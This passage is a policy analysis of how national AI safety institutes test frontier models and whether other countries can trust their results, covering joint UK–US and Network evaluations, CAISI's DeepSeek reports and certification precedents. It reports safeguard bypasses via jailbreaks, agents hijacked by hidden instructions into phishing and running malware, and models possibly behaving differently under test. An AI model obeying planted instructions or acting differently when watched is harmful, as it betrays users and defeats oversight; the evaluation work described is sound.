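The 2024 list would be a good start, but it wouldn't show whether a company or its government was reluctant. For that, the institute would also need to record when it asked for each model, when American agencies finished with it, when British testers received it, and when the company released it. It should also note whether the safeguards were on and whether any government had asked for a delay. It could publish the record six months late, when the models are no longer commercially sensitive.

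If British access regularly began soon after the American review ended, the home government would be controlling the timing. If one company gave its models to the institute promptly and another didn't, with the same US agencies reviewing both, the companies would account for the difference. The entry for Mythos 5.1 would be especially useful. If the institute received the model within days of the October reversal, the White House had probably been holding up access. If the institute was still waiting in December, either Anthropic had its own reasons for the delay or the reversal was narrower than ministers suggested.

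## Which test results other countries believe

When UK AISI or CAISI publishes a finding about a model, officials in other countries have to judge whether it is true, usually without the test questions and often without the staff to check it. They might reasonably trust a result that several countries produced together more than one that a government published about a rival's products. The main results of the second kind are CAISI's reports on Chinese models. Joint results are scarcer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) found three published joint exercises by the Network, held in 2024 and 2025.

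### The British and American tests of 2024

In late 2024, UK AISI and CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, tested two American models together. They published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* in November and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* in December. The institutes shared access to the models and wrote a joint report on each, but each institute ran its own tasks. They compared each new model with several older ones and gave the developer their findings before release.

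On hacking, the two halves of each report point in opposite directions.

| New model | Tester | Hacking tasks | New model solved | Best comparison model solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | CAISI | 40 public challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | UK AISI | "Apprentice" level tasks from a set of 47, mostly private | 36% | 29% |
| o1 | CAISI | 40 public challenges | 45% | 35% |
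| o1 | UK AISI | "Apprentice" level tasks from a set of 47, mostly private | 36% | 46% |

An official who read only the American half would have thought o1 was a step forward in hacking, but the British half would have given the opposite impression. Neither institute necessarily made a mistake, because they used different tasks. Much of o1's lead in the American test came from three cryptography challenges that no other model solved. The institutes also warned that small differences might be noise.

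Scores for the same models also changed between the two reports. In November, no model solved more than 36% of UK AISI's apprentice-level tasks. In December, the best of the comparison models solved 46%, although UK AISI had tested all of them in November on what appears to be the same set of challenges. CAISI's best score for these older models on a different test, which involved improving machine-learning models, fell from 57% to 49%.

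The most likely cause is that both institutes redesigned the software that let models act as agents, because the test version of o1 had trouble using software tools. This may have affected the older models too. If so, a change in set-up could shift one institute's score for the same model by about ten points within a month.

CAISI and UK AISI agreed that Sonnet's safeguards could be bypassed. CAISI bypassed them in most cases with publicly known techniques, and UK AISI did so routinely with public and private ones. Readers in other countries have fairly good reason to believe this, because the two teams reached the same conclusion with different methods. CAISI's biology findings lack this support because UK AISI decided not to publish its own.

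### Why three teams got different scores

For its first exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) chose Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Teams from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested it in October and November 2024, using the same school maths problems and the same reading test, in which some questions had no answer in the passage.

| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
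|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (share correct) | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading (a score combining accuracy and completeness) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On the maths test, all the teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but their first results differed by more than five points. They shared their code, read the transcripts together, and found that the differences came from how each team's software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much it let the model write. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose by more than six points.

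The gap on the reading test had a different cause. The American team asked the model to reason before answering and spent extra time improving the instructions it gave the model, while the other teams used basic instructions. Debugging would not remove this gap, because the teams had chosen to put different amounts of effort into prompting. A government that wants to know what a skilled attacker could get from a model would prefer the American approach, while one that wants to know what ordinary users will see might prefer the British one.

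These were easy tests, and the Network admitted that strong models had nearly mastered two of them. Hacking tests involve many more choices, so results from teams working separately would probably differ more. The maths error was found only because three teams had run the same test and shared their code with each other. A foreign official reading only Singapore's first figure would have had no reason to doubt it.

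### Ten languages and several legal systems

Nine of the Network's ten members took part in the second exercise, including most of those that had not joined the pilot. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages from English and French to Telugu and Kiswahili. The United States, which had helped lead the pilot, isn't listed as a participant. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the exercise, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025).

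The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model past its safeguards). Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems. A third AI model and institute staff who knew the language then each judged whether the answers were acceptable.

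Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English, and weakest against jailbreaking. In Japan's own analysis, attacks on one of the models succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. One exception was privacy, which both models protected less well in English than in some other languages.

Human and AI judges disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. They usually disagreed when an answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway, which the AI judge often accepted. On a set of prompts about crime, privacy and copyright, Japanese staff rejected 81 of one model's 400 answers. The AI judge had accepted 40 of those 81, so a testing body that relied on it alone would have missed about half the failures.

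People also disagreed with each other, sometimes in ways that more careful work wouldn't resolve. Canada's institute pointed out that one prompt treated T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as copyrighted, although its copyright had expired in Canada, so a model that reproduced the poem would break the test's rules without breaking Canadian law. On another prompt, the French grader thought an answer about disabling copyright protection was detailed enough to follow, and the English grader didn't. Vij and colleagues still attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote.

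### Testing agents together

The same nine members then tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls this the Network's largest exercise so far. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the work on hacking.

In the tests for fraud and data leaks, two agents were given 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent but either involved a file or web page with a hidden malicious instruction or were vague enough that a careless agent might send private data to the wrong person. The tools were simulated, so the agents' actions didn't affect real people.

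The larger model behaved acceptably in 46% of cases on average and the smaller one in 23%, well below the scores in the earlier test of conversations. But an agent could also fail an innocent task because it couldn't use the tools. In Farsi, agents seemed better at resisting hidden instructions than in English, but the scores alone were misleading. Canadian staff read the transcripts and concluded that the agents were often just not skilled enough to carry out the instructions. They expected the apparent safety to disappear as the models' Farsi improved.

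In tests of hacking ability, UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on two public benchmarks. They started from a common set-up and changed one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference. Removing one of an agent's tools or rewording its instructions had no clear effect, and the agent solved almost no further tasks when it could process twice as much text. The choice of benchmark mattered most. More randomness in the answers worsened one model's performance but not the other's.

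Faults in the test environment were a bigger worry. A keyword search found signs of them in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one task gave the wrong name for a file the agent had to open, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Anyone using these scores to judge how dangerous the models were might have underestimated the danger.

### What a partner in a joint test can vouch for

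Taking part in a test gives a country better grounds for believing the results, though how much better depends on what its staff did. Adan and colleagues coded each member's role in the three exercises and found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models. Kenya graded answers in one exercise and later wrote ten fraud tasks and their tools, but the published documents don't record Kenyan staff running a model. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, ran tests that others had designed.

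Adan and colleagues conclude that participation alone doesn't enable a country to test independently, which means choosing, running, publishing and repeating a test on its own terms. Believing a result requires less than this. Kenyan staff read what the models wrote in Kiswahili, so they can vouch for the grading, but not easily for the settings Singapore used. The maths test showed that a hidden setting can change a score by several points. The roles described here come from published documents, so Kenya may have done more than they record.

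The joint reports also have limited practical use. Vij and colleagues name the two models they tested but label the scores "Model A" and "Model B", and Seah and colleagues don't name their models at all. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says the aim was improving testing methods, "not ranking models". That probably made it easier for nine governments to work together, since none had to criticise a partner's company. But a ministry can't use a score for "Model B" to decide whether to buy a model. So far, the joint tests have given members reasons to trust each other's methods and staff, but almost no findings they could act on.

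### CAISI's 2025 report on DeepSeek

CAISI names the models it criticises. On 30 September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built with universities and other federal agencies. Its main findings were:

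- **Performance.** The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.
- **Cost.** One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best to perform at a similar level on 13 benchmarks.
- **Hijacking.** Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.
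- **Jailbreaking.** When testers used a common technique for getting past safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests. The figure for the American models was 8%.
- **Political narratives.** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so CAISI was reporting DeepSeek's best results on security.

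Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described the report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The measurements don't support so broad a claim, because CAISI had tested only one developer from outside the United States, a Chinese one. American AI is also foreign to a Canadian official, and nine months later Lutnick's department showed how suddenly Canadians could lose access to it. The word "adversary" did have a basis in CAISI's official duties, which already included assessing adversaries' systems.

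A reader in Brasília could ignore what Lutnick says about an AI agent's developer and still take the hijacking figure seriously, because his remarks don't affect how often the agent follows planted instructions. But the people who chose the tests worked for him, so the reader may doubt that they chose fairly.

### Were the comparisons fair?

Some objections concern how CAISI ran the models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI used local copies of the models' weights, not the developers' own online services. That is possible for DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, which are open-weight, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4. So CAISI probably used those two through the companies' servers, where filters separate from the model may block harmful requests. If so, the filters would account for part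 of the jailbreaking gap.

CAISI could fairly reply that a bank which downloads DeepSeek gets the model without DeepSeek's filters, so the bank needs to know how safe the unfiltered model is. The fairest comparison would be with gpt-oss, which is also open-weight. If gpt-oss resisted jailbreaks nearly as well as GPT-5 did, the filters can't explain much of the gap. But resistance to jailbreaks matters only up to a point, because people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards however strong they are, as CAISI pointed out in its later assessment of GLM-5.2.

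The cost comparison is easier to dispute. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that CAISI compared V3.1 with a smaller American model to match their performance, and acknowledged limits in the comparison. iHLS, a security trade site, also reports that CAISI matched the models by performance, not size. This is reasonable for a customer who wants a job done at the lowest price. But many organisations choose an open-weight model to run on computers they already own, so their costs depend more on electricity and staff than on a listed price.

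In its political test, CAISI looked only for the Chinese government's narratives, because the White House had told it to look for foreign influence in adversaries' systems. A model trained in the United States might repeat misleading American official claims, and the test wouldn't detect them. An Indian or Brazilian official would want a test that checks for both.

Results can also depend on the language of the test. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from another Chinese developer, it found that the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic, according to NIST. A Mexican ministry might reasonably worry less about such a model than a Taiwanese ministry would. By contrast, iHLS reports that DeepSeek's answers to 190 questions on Chinese history and politics followed the party's line in both Chinese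 and English. CAISI expanded its set of questions between the two reports, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

### Does CAISI publish good news about Chinese models?

CAISI's later reports include findings favourable to Chinese models. This is some evidence that it would have published such findings earlier if it had made them, which a foreign ministry might doubt. In May 2026, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was up to 53% cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks and up to 41% more expensive on the other two. This reversed its 2025 finding on cost. CAISI also said GLM-5.2 may be more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaking than other Chinese open-weight models, although the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

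These reports suggest that CAISI's staff accurately report what they measure. They don't rule out bias in which tests CAISI chooses or which reports it publishes. Even a finding that Chinese models are cheap and improving can help an American official who wants stricter export controls or a larger budget. A CAISI report that found a serious weakness in an American model and none in its Chinese rival would be better evidence of impartiality.

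### How CAISI measures a lag in months

The most quotable figure in the May report is that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI calculated it with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who sit exams of varying difficulty. Each model gets one ability score, θ, and each task gets a difficulty score, δ. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between them:

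p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of success. A computer finds the scores that best fit the whole record of successes and failures. Because the method accounts for each task's difficulty, it can put models on one scale even if they haven't all attempted the same tasks, which a simple average can't do fairly.

CAISI scored the models' abilities on a scale where every 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. For a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, these scores imply a success rate of about 75% for Opus 4.6 and 93% for GPT-5.5. CAISI also compared trend lines for leading American and Chinese models to express the gap in months. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight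 months earlier.

According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 performed as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. The scores on each benchmark help explain the disagreement.

| Subject | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 44% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% |
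| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 46% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 96% |

DeepSeek V4 scored within seven points of GPT-5.5 on six benchmarks and more than 30 points behind on three others. CAISI gave each subject equal weight, and hacking and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each, so the three benchmarks with large gaps carry half the weight among these nine. Weighting every benchmark equally would have reduced their share to a third and probably produced a shorter lag.

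Outsiders also can't freely run two of those three tests. CAISI built PortBench and hasn't published it, and the ARC Prize Foundation keeps the questions in this version of ARC-AGI-2 mostly private. DeepSeek V4 may have done worse on these hidden questions because its training covered material similar to the public tests. But a sceptic in Beijing could reply that CAISI found the largest gaps on tests that outsiders couldn't check.

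As precautions, CAISI chose all its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to check that it was running the model properly. Using ARC-AGI-2 also helps, because a private foundation holds the questions and an American office can't quietly change them.

### Why CAISI and UK AISI give different lags

UK AISI's July 2026 estimate was shorter, at four to seven months for DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, but the two institutes measured different things. UK AISI looked only at hacking and compared open-weight models with closed ones. CAISI combined five subjects and compared Chinese models with American ones, some of which are open-weight. If DeepSeek V4-Pro was at the seven-month end of UK AISI's range, the institutes nearly agree about it.

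The choice of subject doesn't easily explain the difference, because hacking was one of DeepSeek V4's worst subjects in the American test, and a test of hacking alone should have produced a longer lag. The British tasks may have suited the model better, or the institutes may have set different limits on how long it could work. CAISI allowed agents the equivalent of a million tokens (chunks of text) per hacking task, and a model that works slowly but steadily would do better with a higher limit. CAISI also estimated part of DeepSeek V4's hacking score from a sample of the tasks.

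A lag in months is a flawed measure because it depends on when American companies release their models. The same Chinese model can seem to fall behind overnight when OpenAI launches a new one. Officials who want to know whether criminals can use an open-weight model against their hospitals would learn more from a list of the attacks it can complete.

### What would give outsiders reason to believe

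Open code and transcripts seem to do more to make a result believable than a tester's good reputation. The teams corrected the Singaporean maths score, for example, after sharing their code. Publishing the details also lets outsiders catch mistakes. In their detailed analysis, Seah and colleagues find that higher randomness hurt the agent they call Model E, but their summary of key findings attributes the decline to Model F.

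A testing body can be open and still keep some questions secret. It could publish half of its questions and withhold the rest. If models did about equally well on both halves, outsiders would have some reason to trust the secret half. If a model did much worse on the secret half, its developer may have trained it on the public questions, or the secret questions may be harder. Testers from a third country could review the secret questions under a promise of secrecy and report which explanation is right.

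Running the same tests on domestic models makes the results more credible abroad only if those models could do badly. American models could have failed CAISI's hijacking and jailbreaking tests, but they were unlikely to do badly on its test of Chinese political narratives. A test of political narratives would persuade more people abroad if it included misleading claims from several governments and people from different countries wrote the questions.

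The developer can also help catch testing errors. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI received the findings before the public did, so they could point out a faulty set-up. CAISI's check against DeepSeek's published score guards against some of the same errors, but DeepSeek's engineers would know far more about how their model should run. A fair tester might give any developer, Chinese or American, two weeks to comment, and then publish the comments beside its own reply. The developer shouldn't be able to block publication, because outsiders would doubt favourable results if it could.

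### A fair trial of credibility

Researchers could test both whether officials distrust CAISI's results and whether that distrust is justified. CAISI would first publish its plan and a margin of error for each finding, then test one Chinese and one American open-weight model on the same tasks. UK AISI and an institute from a country allied with neither the US nor China, such as India's, would later repeat the work on their own computers. The organisers would need to pay for that computing, or the Indian team might have to grade answers from someone else's run.

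Before the repeat tests, officials and technical advisers in perhaps 20 other countries would read CAISI's report and estimate the chance that each finding would be reproduced. Asking for a forecast is better than asking whether they trust CAISI, because officials can have diplomatic reasons to praise or criticize the United States.

If the officials gave CAISI's criticisms of the Chinese model worse odds of holding up than its criticisms of the American one, they would be discounting for bias, and the repeat tests would show whether they were right to. If both sets of findings held up equally well, CAISI could cite that record the next time a commerce secretary talked about adversaries. If the findings about the Chinese model failed more often, foreign governments would have test data to justify waiting for a second institute's results before believing CAISI's.

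## What it would take for one country's test to count in another

A builder in Singapore can use steel that a German laboratory tested, and a Kenyan airline can fly an aircraft that American officials certified, without anyone repeating the whole test. The governments involved still check the foreign testers, limit what they accept from them, and keep a way to stop accepting it.

Recognition of another country's safety tests is still a proposal for frontier AI. Laboratories, measurement institutes, cybersecurity agencies and aviation regulators have all made this kind of recognition work, but they have also seen it fail in ways that AI testers would have to guard against.

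### Accredited laboratories

A laboratory that wants other countries to accept its reports usually starts with ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for laboratory competence. The laboratory applies to an accreditation body, such as the UK Accreditation Service, whose assessors read the laboratory's procedures, watch its staff run tests, and check that the equipment is calibrated and that the staff estimate uncertainty properly. The laboratory also takes part in proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their results. Accreditation covers only named tests, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in water isn't automatically accredited to measure lead in blood.

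The accreditation bodies also inspect each other. Under an arrangement they signed in 2000 through the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), a body that passes this inspection can expect the others to treat the laboratories it accredits as equal to those they accredit themselves. Regulators still decide for themselves whether to accept a foreign report.

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) relies on accreditation when deciding which laboratories may test phones, routers and other devices for the American market. On 9 June 2026 the FCC began to withdraw recognition from a laboratory that had "apparently willfully and repeatedly" supplied false results. Accreditation assessors can establish that a laboratory is able to test well, but they can easily miss results made up between their visits.

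Competent and honest laboratories can also lose recognition for political reasons. Until 2015, the FCC accepted tests only from the United States and from countries that had agreed to accept American tests in return. The FCC says that after it dropped that condition, more than 75% of testing took place in countries without such an agreement. It has since refused or withdrawn recognition for 23 laboratories that it says adversary governments control. In April 2026 the FCC proposed to restore the condition for all foreign laboratories, and its draft extended the proposal to the bodies that accredit them.

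Tom's Hardware's *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from certifying electronics* reports that 27 of the affected laboratories belong to large Western testing firms such as SGS and TÜV Rheinland, though it wrongly treats the proposal as a ban already in force. Those laboratories would lose recognition because of their location, regardless of the quality of their work. An AI testing body could lose foreign recognition in the same way if its government refused to accept other countries' tests.

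### Measurement institutes and the meaning of agreement

National measurement institutes maintain each country's standards for units such as the kilogram, second and volt. In 1999 their directors agreed to recognise each other's standards and calibration certificates, on condition that the institutes regularly compare their work. In a typical comparison, several institutes measure the same object in turn and send their results to an organiser, who calculates a reference value and publishes how far each result was from it. Institutes also declare what they can measure and how precisely, and experts from other institutes review these claims before they enter a public database.

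Even here, institutes' results don't always agree. In 2019 scientists redefined the kilogram in terms of a constant of nature, so that any institute with good enough equipment could in principle make its own standard kilogram. But the best institutes' results didn't yet agree as closely as their stated uncertainties implied, so the institutes decided to use a consensus value until the results came closer together.

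Laboratories often use a simple formula to decide whether two results agree:

E = |x₁ − x₂| / √(U₁² + U₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results, and each U is twice the standard error of the corresponding result. The laboratories agree if E is at most 1.

Suppose institutes in London and Tokyo each run a model ten times on the same hacking task. The model succeeds three times in London and six times in Tokyo, for success rates of 0.3 and 0.6. The standard error of a success rate p over n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.145 for London and 0.155 for Tokyo. Doubling these gives U₁ = 0.29 and U₂ = 0.31, so E is about 0.71. By this measure the two results agree, even though the model succeeded twice as often in Tokyo.

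If each institute runs the task 100 times and sees the same rates, E rises to about 2.2 and they clearly disagree. At these rates, E passes 1 once each institute has done just over 20 runs. Two institutes that want to announce agreement can therefore do so by running very few tests.

Governments could prevent this by deciding beforehand how large a difference matters. To bring the margin of error on the difference down to ten percentage points, each institute might need as many as 200 runs, which is feasible for short questions but hard to manage for a long simulated attack. More runs won't help if one institute has set up the model badly. A high E is only a reason to look for a cause, as the Network's teams did when their maths scores differed.

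### Common Criteria: security agencies that accept each other's tests

The Common Criteria are international rules for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, smart cards and disk encryption. They are the closest precedent for AI testing because national security agencies run many of the schemes that apply them.

A manufacturer first writes a "security target", which states what its product protects and against which threats. A licensed laboratory examines the product at one of seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs), which range from fairly basic checks at EAL1 to an examination of the design in great depth at EAL7. The national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate with a public report. The other countries in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement treat that certificate as valid, so the manufacturer doesn't have to pay for the same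 evaluation in each of them.

Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* lists 18 countries that issue certificates and 13 that only accept them. Five more joined as acceptors between December 2024 and August 2025, bringing the total to 36, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Most of the AI testing Network's members belong to the CCRA.

| Network member | Role in Common Criteria | Body responsible |
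|---|---|---|
| Australia | Issues certificates | Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| Canada | Issues certificates | Communications Security Establishment, the signals intelligence agency |
| France | Issues certificates | ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency |
| Japan | Issues certificates | Information-technology Promotion Agency, which also houses Japan's AI safety institute |
| Singapore | Issues certificates | Cyber Security Agency |
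| South Korea | Issues certificates | IT Security Certification Center |
| United States | Issues certificates | National Information Assurance Partnership, run by the National Security Agency |
| United Kingdom | Accepts them | National Cyber Security Centre |
| Kenya | None | – |
| European Union | None as a bloc, though many member states take part | – |

The membership is good evidence that a security agency's test can count abroad, even among countries that distrust each other. India issues certificates, and Pakistan, represented by its Ministry of Defence, is on paper one of the countries that accept them.

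Accepting certificates costs much less than issuing them. Ethiopia and Bangladesh can use the results without paying for a national scheme. A country can also change its role. Poland only accepted certificates when it joined in 2018, and began issuing them in 2023. New Zealand stopped issuing them because it was contributing too little to justify its status as an issuer.

Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019. Its cybersecurity centre had concluded that evaluating individual products mattered less and less to overall security, and few British companies wanted certificates. Britain still accepts other countries' certificates, so a country can evidently rely on foreign testers for years after it stops certifying products itself.

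### The limit of 2014

Members of the Common Criteria arrangement once recognised each other's certificates up to EAL4. Since September 2014, they have automatically recognised them only up to EAL2, unless the laboratory followed a "collaborative protection profile". This is a set of requirements and tests that government and industry experts write together for one type of product. Under the rules in Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, if Germany certifies a firewall at EAL4 without such a profile, Japan has to recognise it only at EAL2.

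Evaluators at the higher levels have to use more judgement, so it is harder for another country to know whether its own evaluators would have reached the same conclusion. Members agreed to recognise only fairly shallow tests and deeper ones they had helped write. By this logic, governments would be more willing to recognise a jointly written test of whether an AI agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page than another country's overall verdict on a model.

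A smaller group of European countries recognises each other's certificates at higher levels than the wider arrangement does, and the EU's own scheme builds on their agreement, according to the regulation reproduced by Lexaris. The new scheme caused some worry about recognition outside Europe, and Eurosmart (2023), an association of digital security companies, asked EU governments to keep to the wider arrangement until the EU had an equivalent one.

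France and Germany have a separate agreement for tests in which evaluators get a fixed amount of time to examine and attack a product. In ANSSI's *BSZ CSPN mutual recognition agreement*, the two countries' agencies commit to building trust in each other's "technical judgement and competence" through open discussion. This is a promising model for tests of AI safeguards, because the results depend so much on how long skilled people spend trying to break them. An agreement between two institutes would also involve fewer methods to reconcile than one among ten.

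### What the certificates don't cover

Members of the Common Criteria arrangement may refuse a certificate if recognising it would conflict with their own law, and in particular if the product will protect classified information. Pakistan, for example, can refuse an Indian certificate for a product that would protect its military secrets. The exception does little damage to the arrangement because most firewall buyers aren't protecting state secrets.

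A national security exception could do far more damage in AI testing than in other fields. Many countries exempt defence and national security from their AI rules and regulate those areas through unpublished documents, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). If governments could set aside any foreign result that touched on national security, they could set aside most of what UK AISI and CAISI produce. An AI agreement would need a narrower exception, perhaps one limited to models that a government uses for classified work.

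A certificate also doesn't guarantee that a product is secure. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security disclaims any warranty on its *Common Criteria* page, which also carries bulletins about newly found flaws, including several in Citrix network products in October 2026. In 2017, researchers found that chips made by the German company Infineon, which had high-level Common Criteria certificates, generated encryption keys that attackers could work out. Estonia had put the chips in about 750,000 identity cards and had to suspend the cards' digital certificates until holders updated them. Estonian officials had relied on an evaluation done elsewhere, and the evaluators had missed the flaw.

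### China's position

China doesn't belong to the Common Criteria arrangement, but it uses the same criteria. Its national standard, GB/T 18336, is identical to the international one, as the testing company atsec notes in *Update on the IT security standards in China*. Even so, companies need Chinese certification before they can sell certain products there, even if they already have a German certificate. EU SME Centre's *Are there other certification/license requirements for IT products?* counts 4 kinds of network equipment and 34 kinds of security product that need it.

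Foreign companies have disliked the Chinese system for years. *How Chinese Cybersecurity Standards Impact Doing Business In China*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that officials can use the system to obtain source code and favour local firms. According to a 2008 US diplomatic cable published by WikiLeaks, a Chinese official had answered the complaint about source code by saying that China would review it only above a certain level, much as Common Criteria evaluators do above EAL4. The cable gives only the American account of the conversation, but the comparison was fair. Companies would probably object less to a source-code review by a government they trusted.

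Chinese and American AI testers could adopt the same method without either government accepting the other's results. China could join the Common Criteria arrangement as a member that only accepts other members' certificates, if the existing members agreed to admit it. To issue certificates that the others recognised, it would also have to let them assess its certification body.

### Aviation after the Boeing 737 MAX

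The aviation authority in a manufacturer's home country issues the main certificate for an aircraft's design. For Boeing, that is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Authorities elsewhere then validate the certificate. They concentrate on unusual features and on points where their rules differ from American ones, and accept the FAA's work on the rest. The United States and the EU have had an agreement on this since 2011.

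Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software. Foreign authorities had validated a certificate that was based partly on false information from Boeing.

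China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after its second crash, Europe followed a day later, and the FAA a day after that. The FAA let the plane fly again in November 2020, but European regulators did their own review and didn't clear it until January 2021. Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with it only in 2023. European regulators have also examined later Boeing designs more closely.

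The system survived, partly because the FAA let outsiders examine its work. It invited nine foreign authorities, including China's, to join a review of how it had certified the MAX's flight controls, and they criticised it publicly. An AI testing body that missed a serious danger could also invite foreign bodies to review its work. But Europe could judge the MAX for itself only because it had its own aircraft engineers. A country that had closed its AI testing body to save money would have to trust the original tester's claim that the problem was fixed.

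### What AI testing still lacks

Testers of steel and firewalls know exactly what they have tested. A Common Criteria certificate, for example, names one version of a product and normally lasts five years. An AI model can be replaced much sooner, as when Anthropic released Mythos 5 about two months after announcing Mythos. In the 2008 cable, an American official cited estimates that security certification took 4 to 24 months. On that timetable, even a four-month evaluation of Mythos would have finished after its successor appeared. A developer can also change a model's filters or tools without changing its name. Even if the model stays the same, a test that finds no dangerous ability can go out of date because someone may discover a better way to prompt it.

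Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) anticipated part of this problem in *AI Certification*, suggesting that certification schemes emphasise criteria of lasting value, such as ethics training for developers, and update the technical criteria as AI changes. That makes sense for certifying companies, but a government worried about cyberattacks needs the technical criteria most.

AI testers also lack common reference tasks for which the organiser already knows the right answer. They do have a good equivalent of the steel sample, since every copy of an open-weight model is identical. The organiser could, for example, train a model to solve a certain kind of harmless puzzle only when the prompt contains a secret phrase, then send it to ten institutes and see which of them found the hidden ability. That would measure the testers' skill, which comparing scores alone can't do.

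There is no widely recognised accreditation for testing dangerous capabilities either. The main formal standards concern companies' procedures. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the auditors who certify such organisations. A certificate under these standards means that a company has a process for handling risk, but it doesn't show how well the company's model can hack. The European Commission's work on qualifications for evaluators and the British proposal to accredit private testing firms are closer to accrediting capability testing, but neither would oblige another country to accept a result.

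Testers also can't be sure that a model behaves the same way after a test as it does during one. This can badly damage mutual recognition, as it did with cars in the EU, where one country's approval of a car model is valid in all the others. Volkswagen wrote software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted, so drivers across Europe bought cars based on misleading results. Regulators later added tests on real roads. An AI model may behave differently in a test even if nobody designed it to, and testers don't have a dependable equivalent of the road test.

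UK AISI said in 2024 that evaluations couldn't yet act as a "certification" that a system is safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes this statement in its review of proposed treaties. It also describes researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a poor score on a test of dangerous knowledge is more informative than a good one. A model that can't answer biology questions probably can't help a novice make a weapon, but one that can answer them may still be unable to.

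Countries could still recognise a more modest claim. A British report could state that UK AISI tested a named version of a model for 50 hours, with certain tools, and got past its safeguards twice. Another government could accept that as fact but decide for itself whether the model was safe enough.

### Certifying countries instead of models

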